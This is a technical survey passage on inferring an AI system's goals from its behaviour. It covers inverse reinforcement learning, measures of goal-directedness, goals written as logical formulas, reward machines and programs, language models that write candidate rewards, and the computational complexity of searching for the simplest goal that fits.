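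Any goal that a system fails to achieve, or that someone stops it from achieving, has the same problem, and so does a goal of avoiding something. An agent that keeps away from a cliff never visits it, and a subgoal can't have a negative reward anyway. Michini and How also allow subgoals that are sets of states with the same features, which covers more goals. But someone has to choose the features, and the proposed shortcut again considers only combinations that the demonstrator encountered.

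The method also finds subgoals whether or not the system has any. The triangle that ran in circles looked like a device in Orseau and colleagues' test. But if a few cells along its circle were chosen as subgoals, every move would head toward the next one, and the result would look much like that of the successful loop experiment.

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim (2012) also divide behaviour between several goals, but they sample a whole reward function for each. A goal is then no longer limited to one rewarded state, though the search is larger.

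### Counting the goals that a policy serves

We can also use random goals to ask whether a system looks goal-directed at all. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare three ways of generating a policy:

- **Uniform policy sampling (UPS)** picks an action for each state at random.
- **Uniform reward sampling (URS)** draws random rewards, each between −1 and 1, and then finds an optimal policy for them.
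- **Uniform sparsity sampling (USS)** does the same but gives rewards to only some of the states or transitions, and almost nothing to the rest.

They define the goal-directedness of a policy π as a ratio:

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

A policy scores above 1 if random goals produce it more often than random choice does. An earlier post, *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, introduced this score as a measure of "coherence".

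The cat example is small enough to work out in full. The cat can stay or switch in each of the two rooms, so it has four deterministic policies. If we draw a random reward for each room, one room is almost certain to be worth more than the other, and the best policy is to go there and stay. Always staying is never optimal because it can leave the cat in the worse room, and always switching is never optimal because it takes the cat back there every other step.

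| Policy | Probability under UPS | Probability under URS | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen and stay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Go to the hall and stay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Always stay | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Always switch | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

This matches common sense, but it depends on attaching the rewards to rooms. The paper's formal definition attaches them to transitions, so the cat can also get a reward for switching. If the discount factor is close to 1, "always switch" is then optimal for about 29% of random rewards and scores about 1.17. The two policies that settle in one room drop to about 1.42. Some of the random goals are now trivial and just reward switching.

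The table also shows that the method doesn't identify which goal a system has. The cat that settles in the kitchen and the cat that settles in the hall get the same score, because G adds up the probability of every reward function that makes a policy optimal. A high score therefore means that the policy is optimal for many goals. A system can pursue an unusual goal perfectly and still get a low score if its behavior is optimal for hardly any other goal.

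One could find candidate goals by sampling reward functions and keeping those whose optimal policy matches the observed one. For the cat, half of the draws would match. With ten states and four actions, there are 4^10 (about a million) policies, so an average policy would match about one draw in a million.

### Turning the ratio into a classifier

For the same reason, nobody can estimate G in a larger environment by counting. Xu and Rivera train a classifier instead. Imagine flipping a fair coin, then generating a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails. Let p be the probability that a given policy came from URS. By Bayes' rule, the equal chances of heads and tails cancel:

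p = P(π | URS) / (P(π | URS) + P(π | UPS))

Rearranging this gives

G(π) = p / (1 − p)

For the cat that settles in the kitchen, p is ½ / (½ + ¼), or ⅔, and ⅔ divided by ⅓ is 2, as before. A classifier trained on many labelled policies can estimate p for a policy outside its training data, as long as it has learned to distinguish the two kinds of policy.

The same step works for sparse rewards. Dividing P(π | USS) by P(π | UPS) measures how typical a policy is of sparse goals compared with random choice, and dividing by P(π | URS) instead compares sparse goals with dense ones. Xu and Rivera use sparsity as a rough substitute for a simplicity prior, because rewards for a few transitions take less space to write down. But a simple goal isn't always sparse. For example, "Keep the room near 20 degrees" is a short description, but it gives a reward in many states.

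### Tests in random environments and a simulated taxi

The main experiment used 10,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every action had a deterministic outcome, and every state had an action that left the agent where it was (a self-loop). The researchers solved half of the environments for random rewards, gave the other half random policies, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

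The classifiers didn't do this well from the policy and the map of the environment alone, so the researchers supplied features that seemed relevant. The best predictor was whether the policy took self-loops, followed by the number of states directly reachable from those it visited (its "out-arrows"), and then by how long it took to enter a repeating loop. Policies from random rewards had fewer self-loops and more out-arrows. Combining the features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and a neural network did no better than logistic regression.

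Xu and Rivera connect these features with power-seeking, since an agent with more reachable states keeps more options open. A simpler explanation for the self-loops is that a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, because at least one of the four actions in each state keeps the agent there. A policy with a goal only needs to stay put where the rewards are best. Having few self-loops can therefore be a good clue in these environments without being what makes a policy goal-directed. Judged by self-loops alone, the cat that switches rooms forever would look more goal-directed than the cat that settles in the kitchen.

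The method also gave weak results outside the main setting. With these features, classifiers couldn't adequately separate sparse goals from dense ones. When each action led to random states with random probabilities, the optimal policies for 10,000 random reward functions were spread almost evenly over all policies. The most common policy appeared one to three times. In such an environment, nearly every policy would score about 1.

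A further test used Taxi, a standard simulated game with 500 states in which a taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger. The researchers trained 50 policies on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, and a graph neural network learned to tell them apart. A post on this work, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, reported that the classifiers also gave the expected answers for new kinds of policy, but the paper calls these results inconclusive.

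The paper's own checks justify the caution. Xu and Rivera took policies trained to play Taxi and changed 70 to 80 actions at random so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings hardly changed. They then swapped the actions in pairs throughout each policy, which scrambled where the taxi went but left it standing still in mostly the same states. The ratings again stayed the same. They conclude that the classifiers were measuring something other than goal-directedness, such as how often a policy stays where it is. They had no independent measure of how goal-directed a policy is, so they could only compare the ratings with their own expectations.

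### Sparse training in a language model

The last experiment applied the idea to LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight language model from Meta. The model had no obvious states to attach rewards to, so the researchers varied the training signal while fine-tuning it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They computed the loss (the error that training reduces) on every token of the text in the dense version, and on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens in the sparse version.

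A classifier then learned to tell the resulting models apart by their internal activations. When tested on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems, it correctly ranked one-token training as the most sparse, followed by ten-token training and then dense training. The paper reports over 70% accuracy for recognising dense training. The classifier also labelled a model trained by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as sparse with about 66% accuracy.

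Sparse training leaves a trace that carries over to another dataset, but it is much less clear that the trace has anything to do with goals. On average, the error on a randomly chosen token equals the average error over the whole text, so both versions of the loss push the model towards the same behaviour, and the sparse version is only noisier. The classifier may have learned to recognise noisy training, and Xu and Rivera warn that it may be detecting quirks of the fine-tuning process.

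Rajcic and Søgaard dispute that goal-directedness can be read from a model's internals. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without representing cheese.

To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks and then tried to tell from each network's weights which task it had learned. Neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe did better than chance. This shows that a goal needn't be easy to read from weights, but it doesn't refute the LLaMA result, because Xu and Rivera used activations instead of raw weights and asked how a model was trained, not which task it had learned. The objection about noisy training seems more damaging,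 because it applies even if the classifier works perfectly.

### Work since 2024

Nobody seems to have published a direct successor to the sampling ratio. Later measurements for language models, including those in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, mostly use supplied goals again.

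In the maze experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, the share of optimal moves fell steadily as the model's distance from the target increased, up to about 20 steps. A future sampling method would have to account for this pattern. Xu and Rivera propose to allow for imperfect agents by sampling epsilon-greedy policies, which have the same error rate everywhere. A classifier trained on those policies could mistake a model that makes more errors far from its target for one with no target.

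## Searching over goals written as programs, logical formulas or sentences

A sampled reward function is usually a long table of numbers, and a trained network is a long list of weights. Even if such a goal predicts behaviour well, a person can't easily tell what it is. Other methods build goals by using rules to combine primitives, which are parts that already mean something, such as "on a red tile" or "close to a police car". A few primitives can produce more goals than anyone could list, and a person can read each one, but someone still has to supply the primitives.

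### Building the features of a reward

In maximum causal entropy IRL, the researcher lists the features and the algorithm finds their weights. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced an algorithm that also builds the features. It starts from a large collection of simple yes-or-no facts about each state and joins some of them with "and" to produce features such as "at top speed and in the right lane".

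The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first assigns every state a reward so that the demonstrated actions are optimal, keeping these rewards as close as possible to ones that the current features can express. It then fits a regression tree to those rewards. The tree splits the states with a series of yes-or-no questions ("Is the car at top speed?", "Is it in the right lane?") until the states in each group have similar rewards. Each group's answers become a new feature, and the first step runs again with the new features.

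Levine and colleagues tested this on a simulated highway. A "lawful" driver avoided speeding in the right lane, and an "outlaw" avoided speeding near police cars. On a new stretch of road, the policy learned from the lawful driver averaged a speed of 2.31, close to the driver's own 2.41. The policy learned by an older method that only weights the supplied features averaged 1.07, because too many of those features were irrelevant.

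They also helped a rival method that builds features by starting it with one feature, driving at speed 1, which they picked because the other methods kept wrongly driving at that speed. The resulting policy matched the lawful driver's average speed exactly and mispredicted 24.1% of actions, against 22.9% for their own algorithm. Despite the similar error rates, videos showed the rival's policy sometimes speeding in the right lane, which breaks the rule that made the driver lawful.

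In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim replaced the tree with a random walk similar to PolicyWalk. Each step may add a supplied feature to a combination, negate it, remove it, start a new combination or change a weight. The walk tends to accept changes that make the behaviour more probable, and its prior favours using few combinations, built from few supplied features.

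One test used a 32 by 32 grid of coloured objects. The supplied features were statements such as "the nearest red object is less than three cells away". With four colours there are 128 of them. A combination can include each feature, include its negation or leave it out, so there are about 10^61 possible combinations. The true reward was 1 for being less than three cells from the first colour and less than two from the second, −2 for meeting only the first of these conditions, and 0 otherwise. The method found four features:

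| Weight | Feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | Less than 3 from colour 1 and less than 2 from colour 2 |
| −11.53 | Less than 3 from colour 1 but not less than 2 from colour 2 |
| −7.29 | The same, and less than 9 from colour 3 |
| 0.51 | Not less than 9 from colour 3 |

The first two rows have the structure of the true reward. The last two mention a third colour, which the true reward ignores. We can spot this mistake by reading the table, whereas finding it in a neural network would take an investigation. Levine and colleagues' algorithm produced 21 features in the comparison, which would be harder to check.

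Choi and Kim assume that an expert has supplied every feature that might affect the reward. They applied the method to GPS records of 500 trips by San Francisco taxis and report that it predicted the drivers' behaviour with high accuracy. The supplied features described each road's type, speed limit and lanes, and the angle of each turn. The search therefore couldn't have discovered, for example, that a driver avoids steep hills.

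### Formulas about a whole run

These features describe one moment at a time, so they can't express a rule about the order of events. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a yellow charging tile without touching red lava. If it steps in blue water, it must also visit a brown drying tile before it recharges. The paper represents such a goal as a logical formula that a whole run either satisfies or doesn't.

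To score a formula, they compare how often the demonstrations satisfy it with how often random actions would. If these shares are s and r, each demonstration contributes on average

s × log(s/r) + (1 − s) × log((1 − s)/(1 − r))

If all the demonstrations satisfy a formula that random actions satisfy half the time, the formula scores log 2, or about 0.69, per demonstration. If random actions satisfy it only 1% of the time, it scores about 4.6. A formula that every run satisfies, including the random ones, scores zero. Like MEG, this score uses random action as its baseline and is the same for a goal and its opposite. To tell the two apart, the method rules out any formula that the demonstrations satisfy less often than random actions would.

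The researchers chose a grammar that builds formulas from the four colours, "not", "and", "implies", and three expressions about time: "always so far", "at some point so far" and "since". After they removed formulas that no run could satisfy, 930 remained. The search begins with the strictest formulas and works towards looser ones. If a formula is looser than one already considered but no more demonstrations satisfy it, it can't score higher, so the search skips the slow step of calculating how often random actions would satisfy it.

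With five demonstrations, the search took about 95 seconds and did the slow calculation for only 172 of the 930 formulas. The formula it chose required the robot to dry off between stepping in water and recharging, which was the rule the demonstrations were meant to teach.

The score is calculated from only two success rates, so the search avoids the inner planning problem of working out what an agent pursuing each formula would do. However, the underlying probability model is the older kind, which Gleave and Toyer criticised for treating lucky outcomes as if the agent had chosen them.

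The preference for strict formulas can also favor trivial goals. "Follow one of these five exact paths" fits every demonstration and almost no random run, so it would score higher than the correct rule. Every formula that passes the test against random actions has the same prior weight, so the prior would not penalize this one. It is excluded only because the grammar cannot express a whole path. A richer grammar would need a penalty on formula length.

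The researchers supplied sensors for the four colours that mattered and built in the requirement to recharge and avoid lava, so the search only had to find the missing condition about water.

A readable formula still has an advantage over a numerical reward. A reward learned with maximum entropy IRL for only the charging and lava task worked on the original grid, but removing one charging tile made the best path under that reward go through lava. "Never touch red" can't fail this way, because it doesn't trade lava off against a longer walk. However, a formula that is only true or false can't directly express a goal such as "run as fast as possible".

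### Reward machines

A reward machine also handles the order of events, but it does so with a few memory states. It moves between them when certain events happen and gives a reward for some of these moves. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) lists reward machines alongside logical specifications as ways to make an inferred reward interpretable.

The robot's task needs four memory states: dry, wet, finished and failed. Water changes the memory state from dry to wet, and a drying tile changes it back. Recharging while dry leads to "finished", with a reward of 1. Recharging while wet leads to "failed", as does touching lava. If we add the memory state to the MDP, the reward again depends only on the current situation, and ordinary planning methods work.

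To infer such a machine from behaviour, a search has to find both the number of memory states and what each event does in each state. With four memory states and four colours, there are 16 transitions with four possible destinations each, which gives about 4.3 billion machines. A fifth memory state raises this to about 95 trillion. These counts don't include the choice of which moves earn a reward. Gradient ascent doesn't work here because redirecting a transition is a discrete change.

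Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, developed a search for a close relative, an automaton that accepts successful runs and rejects the rest. It alternates between two steps:

1. Guess that certain runs count as successes or failures, choosing guesses that would make the demonstrations more probable.
2. Draw an automaton that agrees with those guesses.

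For example, suppose a wet robot passes a charging tile on its way to a drying tile and then comes back to recharge. The detour would be strange if recharging while wet counted as success. The search can therefore provisionally label the shorter run, in which the robot recharges without drying off first, as a failure and look for an automaton that rejects it. A planner computes a maximum-entropy policy for each automaton, which shows how well that automaton explains the demonstration. The researchers report that one or two demonstrations are enough to identify a task efficiently.

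One or two demonstrations can be enough only if the search favours simple automata. Otherwise, an automaton with a separate memory state for every step can accept the demonstrated path and nothing else, which is again a trivial goal. Favouring small automata rules this out, but finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of labelled runs is computationally hard. Someone also has to decide which events the automaton can respond to, since an automaton with no sensor for water can't have a memory state that means "wet".

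### Goals as programs

The robot's goals came from researchers. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) studied the goals people invent for themselves. They asked participants to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and make up a single-player game. They kept 98 games and translated each by hand into a small programming language.

Every program has a preferences section, which defines the events that count, and a scoring section, which turns those events into points. It may also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. The primitives include types of object, relations such as "in", "on" and "the agent holds", and words about time such as "once", "then" and "until". For a simple throwing game, the preference might be that the player holds a ball and lets go of it, and the ball then comes to rest in the bin. The score would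 be the number of times this happens. An interpreter modelled on a reward machine can calculate the score from a recording of someone playing.

The researchers counted 126 different structures in the games, ignoring which object each one involved. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, but half of the structures appeared only once. Those single appearances make up about 12% of occurrences, which is also roughly the chance that the next structure would be new, according to the Good–Turing estimate. A list of every structure in the dataset would therefore keep missing parts of new games. A grammar does better because it can build new structures from familiar primitives.

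But most of the programs a grammar can build make no sense as games. To find sensible ones, Davidson and colleagues scored programs with a fitness function, a weighted sum of 89 features such as the program's size, whether any part is redundant and how well its parts relate to each other. They set the weights by comparing the 98 human games with copies damaged by changing a random piece of the program.

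The search then uses an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps an archive with one slot for each combination of certain gameplay characteristics. At each step it picks a game from the archive, changes part of it (sometimes by swapping pieces with another game) and calculates the fitness of the result. The new game enters the archive if its slot is empty or holds a less fit game. This prevents variations on one very fit game from filling the archive.

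In a test with 100 new participants, generated games from slots that also contained a human game received ratings that did not differ significantly from those of the human games. In one of these generated games, the player had to stack three blocks on the same taller block. Generated games from slots with no human game scored about 1.4 points lower than human games on a five-point scale of human-likeness. Agreement among the raters was fairly low, so the test could have missed small differences.

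The fitness function in this search rewards resemblance to human games, not a match with observed behaviour, so the search doesn't infer anyone's goal. Davidson and colleagues propose using their programs as a prior for goal inference. Such a prior makes sense for people and would penalise many contrived goals. But it could also penalise an unfamiliar machine's real goal because no person would have thought of it. Even among games, those with higher fitness tended to get lower ratings for creativity.

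### Inferring a program from someone's shots

*Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, a follow-up by Davidson, Todd and colleagues, is a first step towards inferring goals. Participants launched a ball into a two-dimensional scene with bins, conveyor belts, magnets and portals. They invented a goal for each of five levels, wrote a description and a scoring rule, and recorded at least six attempts. One participant wanted to land the ball in a basket, with bonus points for breaking boxes. Of the 107 people who submitted data, the researchers excluded 20 who hadn't followed the instructions. They collected 394 goals in total.

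Each participant had described the goal in ordinary sentences, which the researchers had to translate into programs before a computer could score a shot. A language model wrote the first drafts, and the researchers checked and corrected them. They could compare a program's scores with the points participants had given their own attempts. Sentences are the easiest kind of goal to read, but they are often too vague to calculate with. The earlier paper's example is "I want to do well in school", which has no obvious translation into a program.

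The inference test used 354 of the goals. The computer received two to eight goals that different participants had invented for the same level, along with the shots recorded for one of those goals, and had to identify that goal. With 100 power settings and 360 angles, only 36,000 shots are possible, so the researchers could calculate every shot's score under every goal. They smoothed these scores to allow for near misses and turned them into probabilities with the same exponential rule as in a soft-optimal policy. The computer chose the goal that gave the recorded shots the highest probability.

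Accuracy was well above chance for every number of goals tested, with chance ranging from one in two to one in eight. With four goals to choose from, it was also above chance on both versions of each of the five levels. The paper gives the accuracies only in a graph and describes the method as far from perfect.

The true goal was always among the options, so this is a larger version of the four-balloon experiment. Its goals are much more varied, and participants, not the experimenters, invented them. Davidson and colleagues leave searching for a new program to future work.

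Judging by the paper's own numbers, an open search would be hard. With the true goal, the average negative log-probability of a shot was between 9.6 and 9.8. A uniform guess among 36,000 shots would score 10.5 (assuming natural logarithms), so the true goal makes each shot only about twice as probable as a random guess does. Over six shots, this typically adds up to a factor of between 80 and 200 in favor of the true goal. Under a simplicity prior, that offsets the penalty for about seven bits of description, and even a short program needs far more. Six shots can help to choose between eight given goals, but they couldn't justify picking one program out of all the programs in the language. An open search would need more shots or a better model of how people aim.

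### Language models that write the candidates

Random changes to a program usually make it worse, but a language model can look at what went wrong and write a sensible revision. Eureka (Ma and colleagues, 2023) used this to design rewards. A language model wrote reward code from a description of the task, and the system trained an agent on that code and used the agent's performance to guide the next version. *InterEvolve* (2026) applied a similar loop to humanoid robots, with separate reward code for each stage of a task, and judged every edit by what the robot then did. Both start with a task that someone wants done, whereas in goal inference we start with behaviour and can't say in advance what would count as success.

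Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, adapted the loop for inference. GRACE needs recordings of an expert and recordings of random behaviour, but no description of the task:

1. A language model looks at some of the recordings and writes a set of Python functions, each of which takes a state and returns a reward.
2. Each function gets a score for how well it separates the expert's states from the others, using the same kind of discriminator as adversarial IRL.
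3. The search picks functions to revise and favours those with high scores. The language model sees the code, some states that the function scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and then writes a new version.
4. The best functions survive, and the search returns to step 3.
5. In some experiments, an agent then trains on the best function. Its recordings join the examples of non-expert behaviour, so the next round has to correct any loophole that the agent found.

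(The paper's formula for the score in step 2 can never be higher than zero, so the scores of 1.0 that it reports must measure accuracy instead.)

The main tests used BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with tasks such as going to a red ball or opening a door of a certain colour. With eight expert recordings per task, GRACE's functions perfectly separated the expert's states from random ones on all 20 levels. Agents trained on these functions often did as well as those trained on the true reward.

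BabyAI is public, so the language model may have seen its tasks during training. Sapora and colleagues created three new levels to check for this. On one, where the agent has to open a matching door, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. On another, both groups succeeded only 9% of the time, so that level is of little use for comparing the rewards.

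The result for the matching door shows that separating the recordings isn't the same as finding the goal. If random behaviour rarely opens any door, a function that rewards opening *any* door would separate the two sets almost perfectly. A less worrying explanation is that the reward was correct but gave the agent too little guidance along the way. Sapora and colleagues found on a different level that this can make training fail. The success rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

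The researchers also made the BabyAI problem easier by counting only the last state of each expert recording as a positive example. They could do this because a BabyAI run ends when the agent succeeds. With an unfamiliar system, nobody would know when the agent had succeeded.

Another test used recordings of people setting timers and using a stopwatch on Android phones. The reward code reads a structured text description of the screen, which makes the test a useful step towards studying agents that operate computers. But the non-expert recordings came from other apps, such as the calculator and the calendar, so a function that only checked whether the clock app was open might separate many of the expert states from the non-expert ones.

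Code isn't always easy to read. Sapora and colleagues call GRACE's rewards inherently interpretable, and its search built a library of functions that it reused across tasks. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, by contrast, criticises Eureka's rewards for lacking interpretability and compositional structure. A short function with well-named parts is much easier to check than a neural network, but hundreds of lines of special cases may not be.

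### Inferring the goals of language models

Researchers have also started to apply IRL to language models themselves. Developers often train these models with a reward that another network has learned from people's preferences, and nobody can tell what that reward favours just by inspecting the network. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes IRL as a way to interpret such rewards by inferring objectives from behaviour, and cites Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) as an example.

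If the reconstructed reward is another neural network that scores text, it may predict which answers the model prefers without showing why. As we saw with MEG, every model also has some reward on text that fits it. Writing the candidates as code or sentences would help explain the model's preferences, but it wouldn't rule out rewards that fit trivially, because "reward the model for writing what it usually writes" is a readable sentence. Researchers can check a reconstruction more easily when they know what the model was trained to do, which is also the idea behind audits of models with planted goals.

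### Does a language model remove hand-picking?

A language model makes the list of candidates longer. Nobody had to specify red balls or matching doors for GRACE, or write a grammar for it. The model also revises its candidates based on the observed behaviour, so the search can reach a goal that the model wouldn't have proposed at first. For example, a partly correct function might reward opening any door, and the examples it gets wrong could lead the model to add the condition about colour.

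Using a language model to propose candidate goals works best when the agent's goal resembles something people have written about. Language models are trained on human text and code, which often mention goals like reaching a ball or winning a game. A system trained in an unusual environment might have a goal that hardly anyone has described, such as keeping two meaningless counters equal. The language model could write that goal as a one-line function, but it may never propose it.

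Suppose each call to the model has an independent one in a thousand chance of proposing the right goal. After 2,000 calls, about the number GRACE used for each simulated robot task, there is a 14% chance that the model hasn't proposed it. If the chance per call is one in 100,000, the search misses the goal 98% of the time. Revising proposed goals can improve these odds when half-right goals already score well, but it helps much less when a goal doesn't predict the behaviour until every part is correct.

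We also don't know how likely a language model is to propose any particular goal, so a failed search is harder to interpret than it would be with a grammar. When Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues search 930 formulas and find nothing, they have ruled out 930 specific goals under their scoring rule. If a language model makes 2,000 proposals and none fits, we have ruled out those proposals and little else. Repeating the search with a different model or prompt would help, but models trained on similar text may all overlook the same goals.

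People still make many of the choices. For GRACE, they chose what information the code could use, which recordings counted as non-expert behaviour and how to score a function. The choice of input also affects which goals the language model can find. Sapora and colleagues report that GRACE struggled with a simulated humanoid, and they suspect the model had trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's body.

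A search could combine the two approaches by having a language model write candidates in a fixed grammar while a program checks every short goal in that grammar. The program would show exactly which goals it had ruled out, and the model could propose longer goals, which are too numerous to check one by one.

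## Why the search is computationally hard

A program that checks every short goal has to write down each candidate and work out what a system pursuing it would do. The running time is the number of candidates multiplied by the time each one takes, and both can become too large to be practical. But some versions of the problem are easy, so the difficulty depends on what the search is required to do.

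### The number of candidates

CliffWorld, the grid on which MacDermott and colleagues tested their search, has 40 squares. If each square is worth either 0 or 1, there are 2^40 possible reward functions, or about 1.1 trillion. If it takes a millisecond to compute the best policy for each one, trying them all would take about 35 years. If a square can also be worth −1, it would take about 385 million years.

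Now suppose the system cares about at most three squares, each worth 1. There are 40 ways to choose one square, 780 ways to choose two and 9,880 ways to choose three. That makes 10,700 reward functions, which take about 11 seconds to check. With up to ten squares, there are 1.2 billion, which take two weeks.

Most of the speed therefore comes from assuming the goal is simple. A computer a thousand times faster would cut the 35 years to about 13 days, but adding ten squares to the grid would bring it back to 35 years.

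Goals written as programs have the same problem, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs. At a millisecond each, testing every 20-bit program takes 17 minutes, and testing every 40-bit program takes 35 years. Forty bits is only five characters of ordinary text. A language designed for describing goals can express much more in forty bits, but its designer has already decided which goals have short descriptions.

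Xu and Rivera say that listing all computable reward functions is intractable. Testing only a coarse sample is also risky, because similar rewards can lead to different behaviour. In their example, an agent gets its reward at C, which it reaches from A through B, and two equally good paths lead from A to B. Adding a tiny reward to one path makes the other suboptimal, which rules out half of the policies that used to be optimal. Soft-optimal policies change smoothly with the rewards, and gradient ascent relies on this smoothness.

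### Finding any goal that fits

A search can be easy even when there are many candidates. If each square in CliffWorld can be worth any number, there are infinitely many reward functions. But if we know the MDP and the system's policy is optimal, a computer needs only a fraction of a second to find one that fits.

This works because Ng and Russell's condition is a set of linear inequalities. With four actions, each of the 40 squares gives three inequalities, one for each action the system doesn't take, so there are 120 inequalities in 40 unknown rewards. Finding rewards that satisfy them is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time (the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). If two reward functions satisfy the inequalities, so does any average of the two, so the solutions form a single region and the algorithm can't get stuck at a local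 optimum, a point that is better than its neighbors but isn't a solution.

Systems that make mistakes can be just as easy. Suppose we know the probability of every action, and the system is soft-optimal with β = 1. We can then choose any value V for each state and calculate

R(state, action) = log π(action | state) + V(state) − γ × E[V(next state)]

where γ is the discount factor. Every choice of V gives a reward that fits perfectly, and choosing V = 0 gives the trivial goal that pays the logarithm of each action's probability. To exclude rewards that depend on the action, we can require R to be the same for all four actions in a square. In CliffWorld that gives 120 linear equations in the 40 values. If they have a solution, ordinary algebra finds it.

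Real behaviour will rarely satisfy 120 equations exactly, so we usually have to search for the best approximation. But the main limitation of these easy methods is that they return only some goal that fits, when there are usually many.

### Finding the simplest goal that fits

Suppose someone offers a monkey bags of mixed food, one at a time. If the monkey accepts a bag, it gets one random item from that bag, and if it refuses, it gets nothing. The monkey accepts every bag. We assume that it strictly prefers each bag to getting nothing, and that it considers no food worse than getting nothing.

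We can easily find a reward function that fits by saying that the monkey likes every food. But if we want the explanation in which it likes as few foods as possible, we need the smallest set of foods that includes at least one item from every bag. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and finding one would also give us polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known ones.

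Each bag is a state in an MDP, so this is an inverse reinforcement learning problem. Mathematicians already knew that it is NP-hard in general to solve a set of linear inequalities using the fewest non-zero numbers, but the inequalities that come from an MDP might have been an easy special case. The monkey example shows that they aren't, even when every decision is a single step and needs no planning.

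A common substitute is to penalise the total size of the rewards, which keeps the problem a linear program. This often gives a sparse answer but doesn't guarantee the sparsest one. Suppose the monkey chooses three bags, containing an apple and a nut, a nut and a fig, and a fig and an apple. Liking any two foods explains all three choices. If the contents of each bag must be worth at least 1, making two foods worth 1 each gives a total of 2. Making all three worth ½ each gives a total of only 1.5, so minimising the total leads us to conclude that the monkey likes all three foods.

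For many purposes an approximation is enough. We can repeatedly pick the food that appears in the most unexplained bags. With 100 bags, this method never picks more than about five times the minimum number of foods, and it usually picks far fewer than that.

The search is also hard for goals that depend on past events. Finding the smallest automaton that agrees with a set of labelled runs is NP-hard, which affects any search for the simplest reward machine.

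If a goal can be any program, the length of its shortest description is its Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. Finding a program that specifies the goal proves that the complexity is at most that program's length. But to prove that no shorter program specifies it, we would have to know what all the shorter ones do. Some of them run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. If we limit running time, we can check them all, but the number of programs to check still doubles with each extra bit of length.

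### Working out what a goal predicts

When a system has to plan, as the monkey did not, the search must solve the inner planning problem, and the search by MacDermott and colleagues solves it again after every adjustment to the goal. This takes little computation in CliffWorld. Wind gives each move at most two outcomes, so the backward pass needs about 40 × 4 × 2 = 320 multiplications per step, or 32,000 for a run of 100 steps. A millisecond per goal is therefore a reasonable guess.

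Planning in an MDP like this takes polynomial time. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that it is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved in polynomial time. Splitting the work across many processors therefore probably wouldn't make it much faster, unless every action has only one possible outcome. This hardly matters for a goal search, which can give each processor a different goal.

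The search becomes much harder when the system can't see the whole state. A mouse that can smell cheese but doesn't know where it is has to choose its move based on everything it has smelled so far. If each sniff has two possible results, there are about a million possible histories after 20 sniffs. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning a limited number of steps under partial observation is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers think it includes problems much harder than those in NP. Even with unlimited time to prepare, there is most likely no efficient way to choose optimal actions as the observations arrive.

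If the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable. No algorithm can tell in every case whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. The corresponding approximation problems are also undecidable.

According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, considering only policies that a small program can carry out lowers the difficulty of finding the best one from PSPACE-complete to NP^PP-complete. Roughly, one can guess a small policy and then check how well it does, but the checking is still hard because it involves adding up the probabilities of very many possible runs.

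All these results assume that someone has listed every state, but most environments have too many states to list. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) compares such lists with compact descriptions, which represent a state by a set of yes-or-no facts. In its example of building a sand castle, the only facts are whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building the castle succeeds half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one.

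Two facts give only four states, so planning is easy. For instance, an agent with time for two actions does better by trying to build the castle twice (a 44% chance of success) than by digging first and then building (37.5%). With 40 facts, the description might be 20 times as long, but there would be about a trillion states. Planning from a compact description is EXP-complete, so some cases provably take exponential time.

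| Planning problem | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| States listed, current state visible | P-complete |
| States listed, no observations, limited steps | NP-complete |
| States listed, partial observations, limited steps, small policies only | NP^PP-complete |
| States listed, partial observations, limited steps | PSPACE-complete |
| States listed, partial observations, unlimited steps | Undecidable |
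| Compact description, current state visible, polynomial number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Compact description, current state visible, no such limit | EXP-complete |

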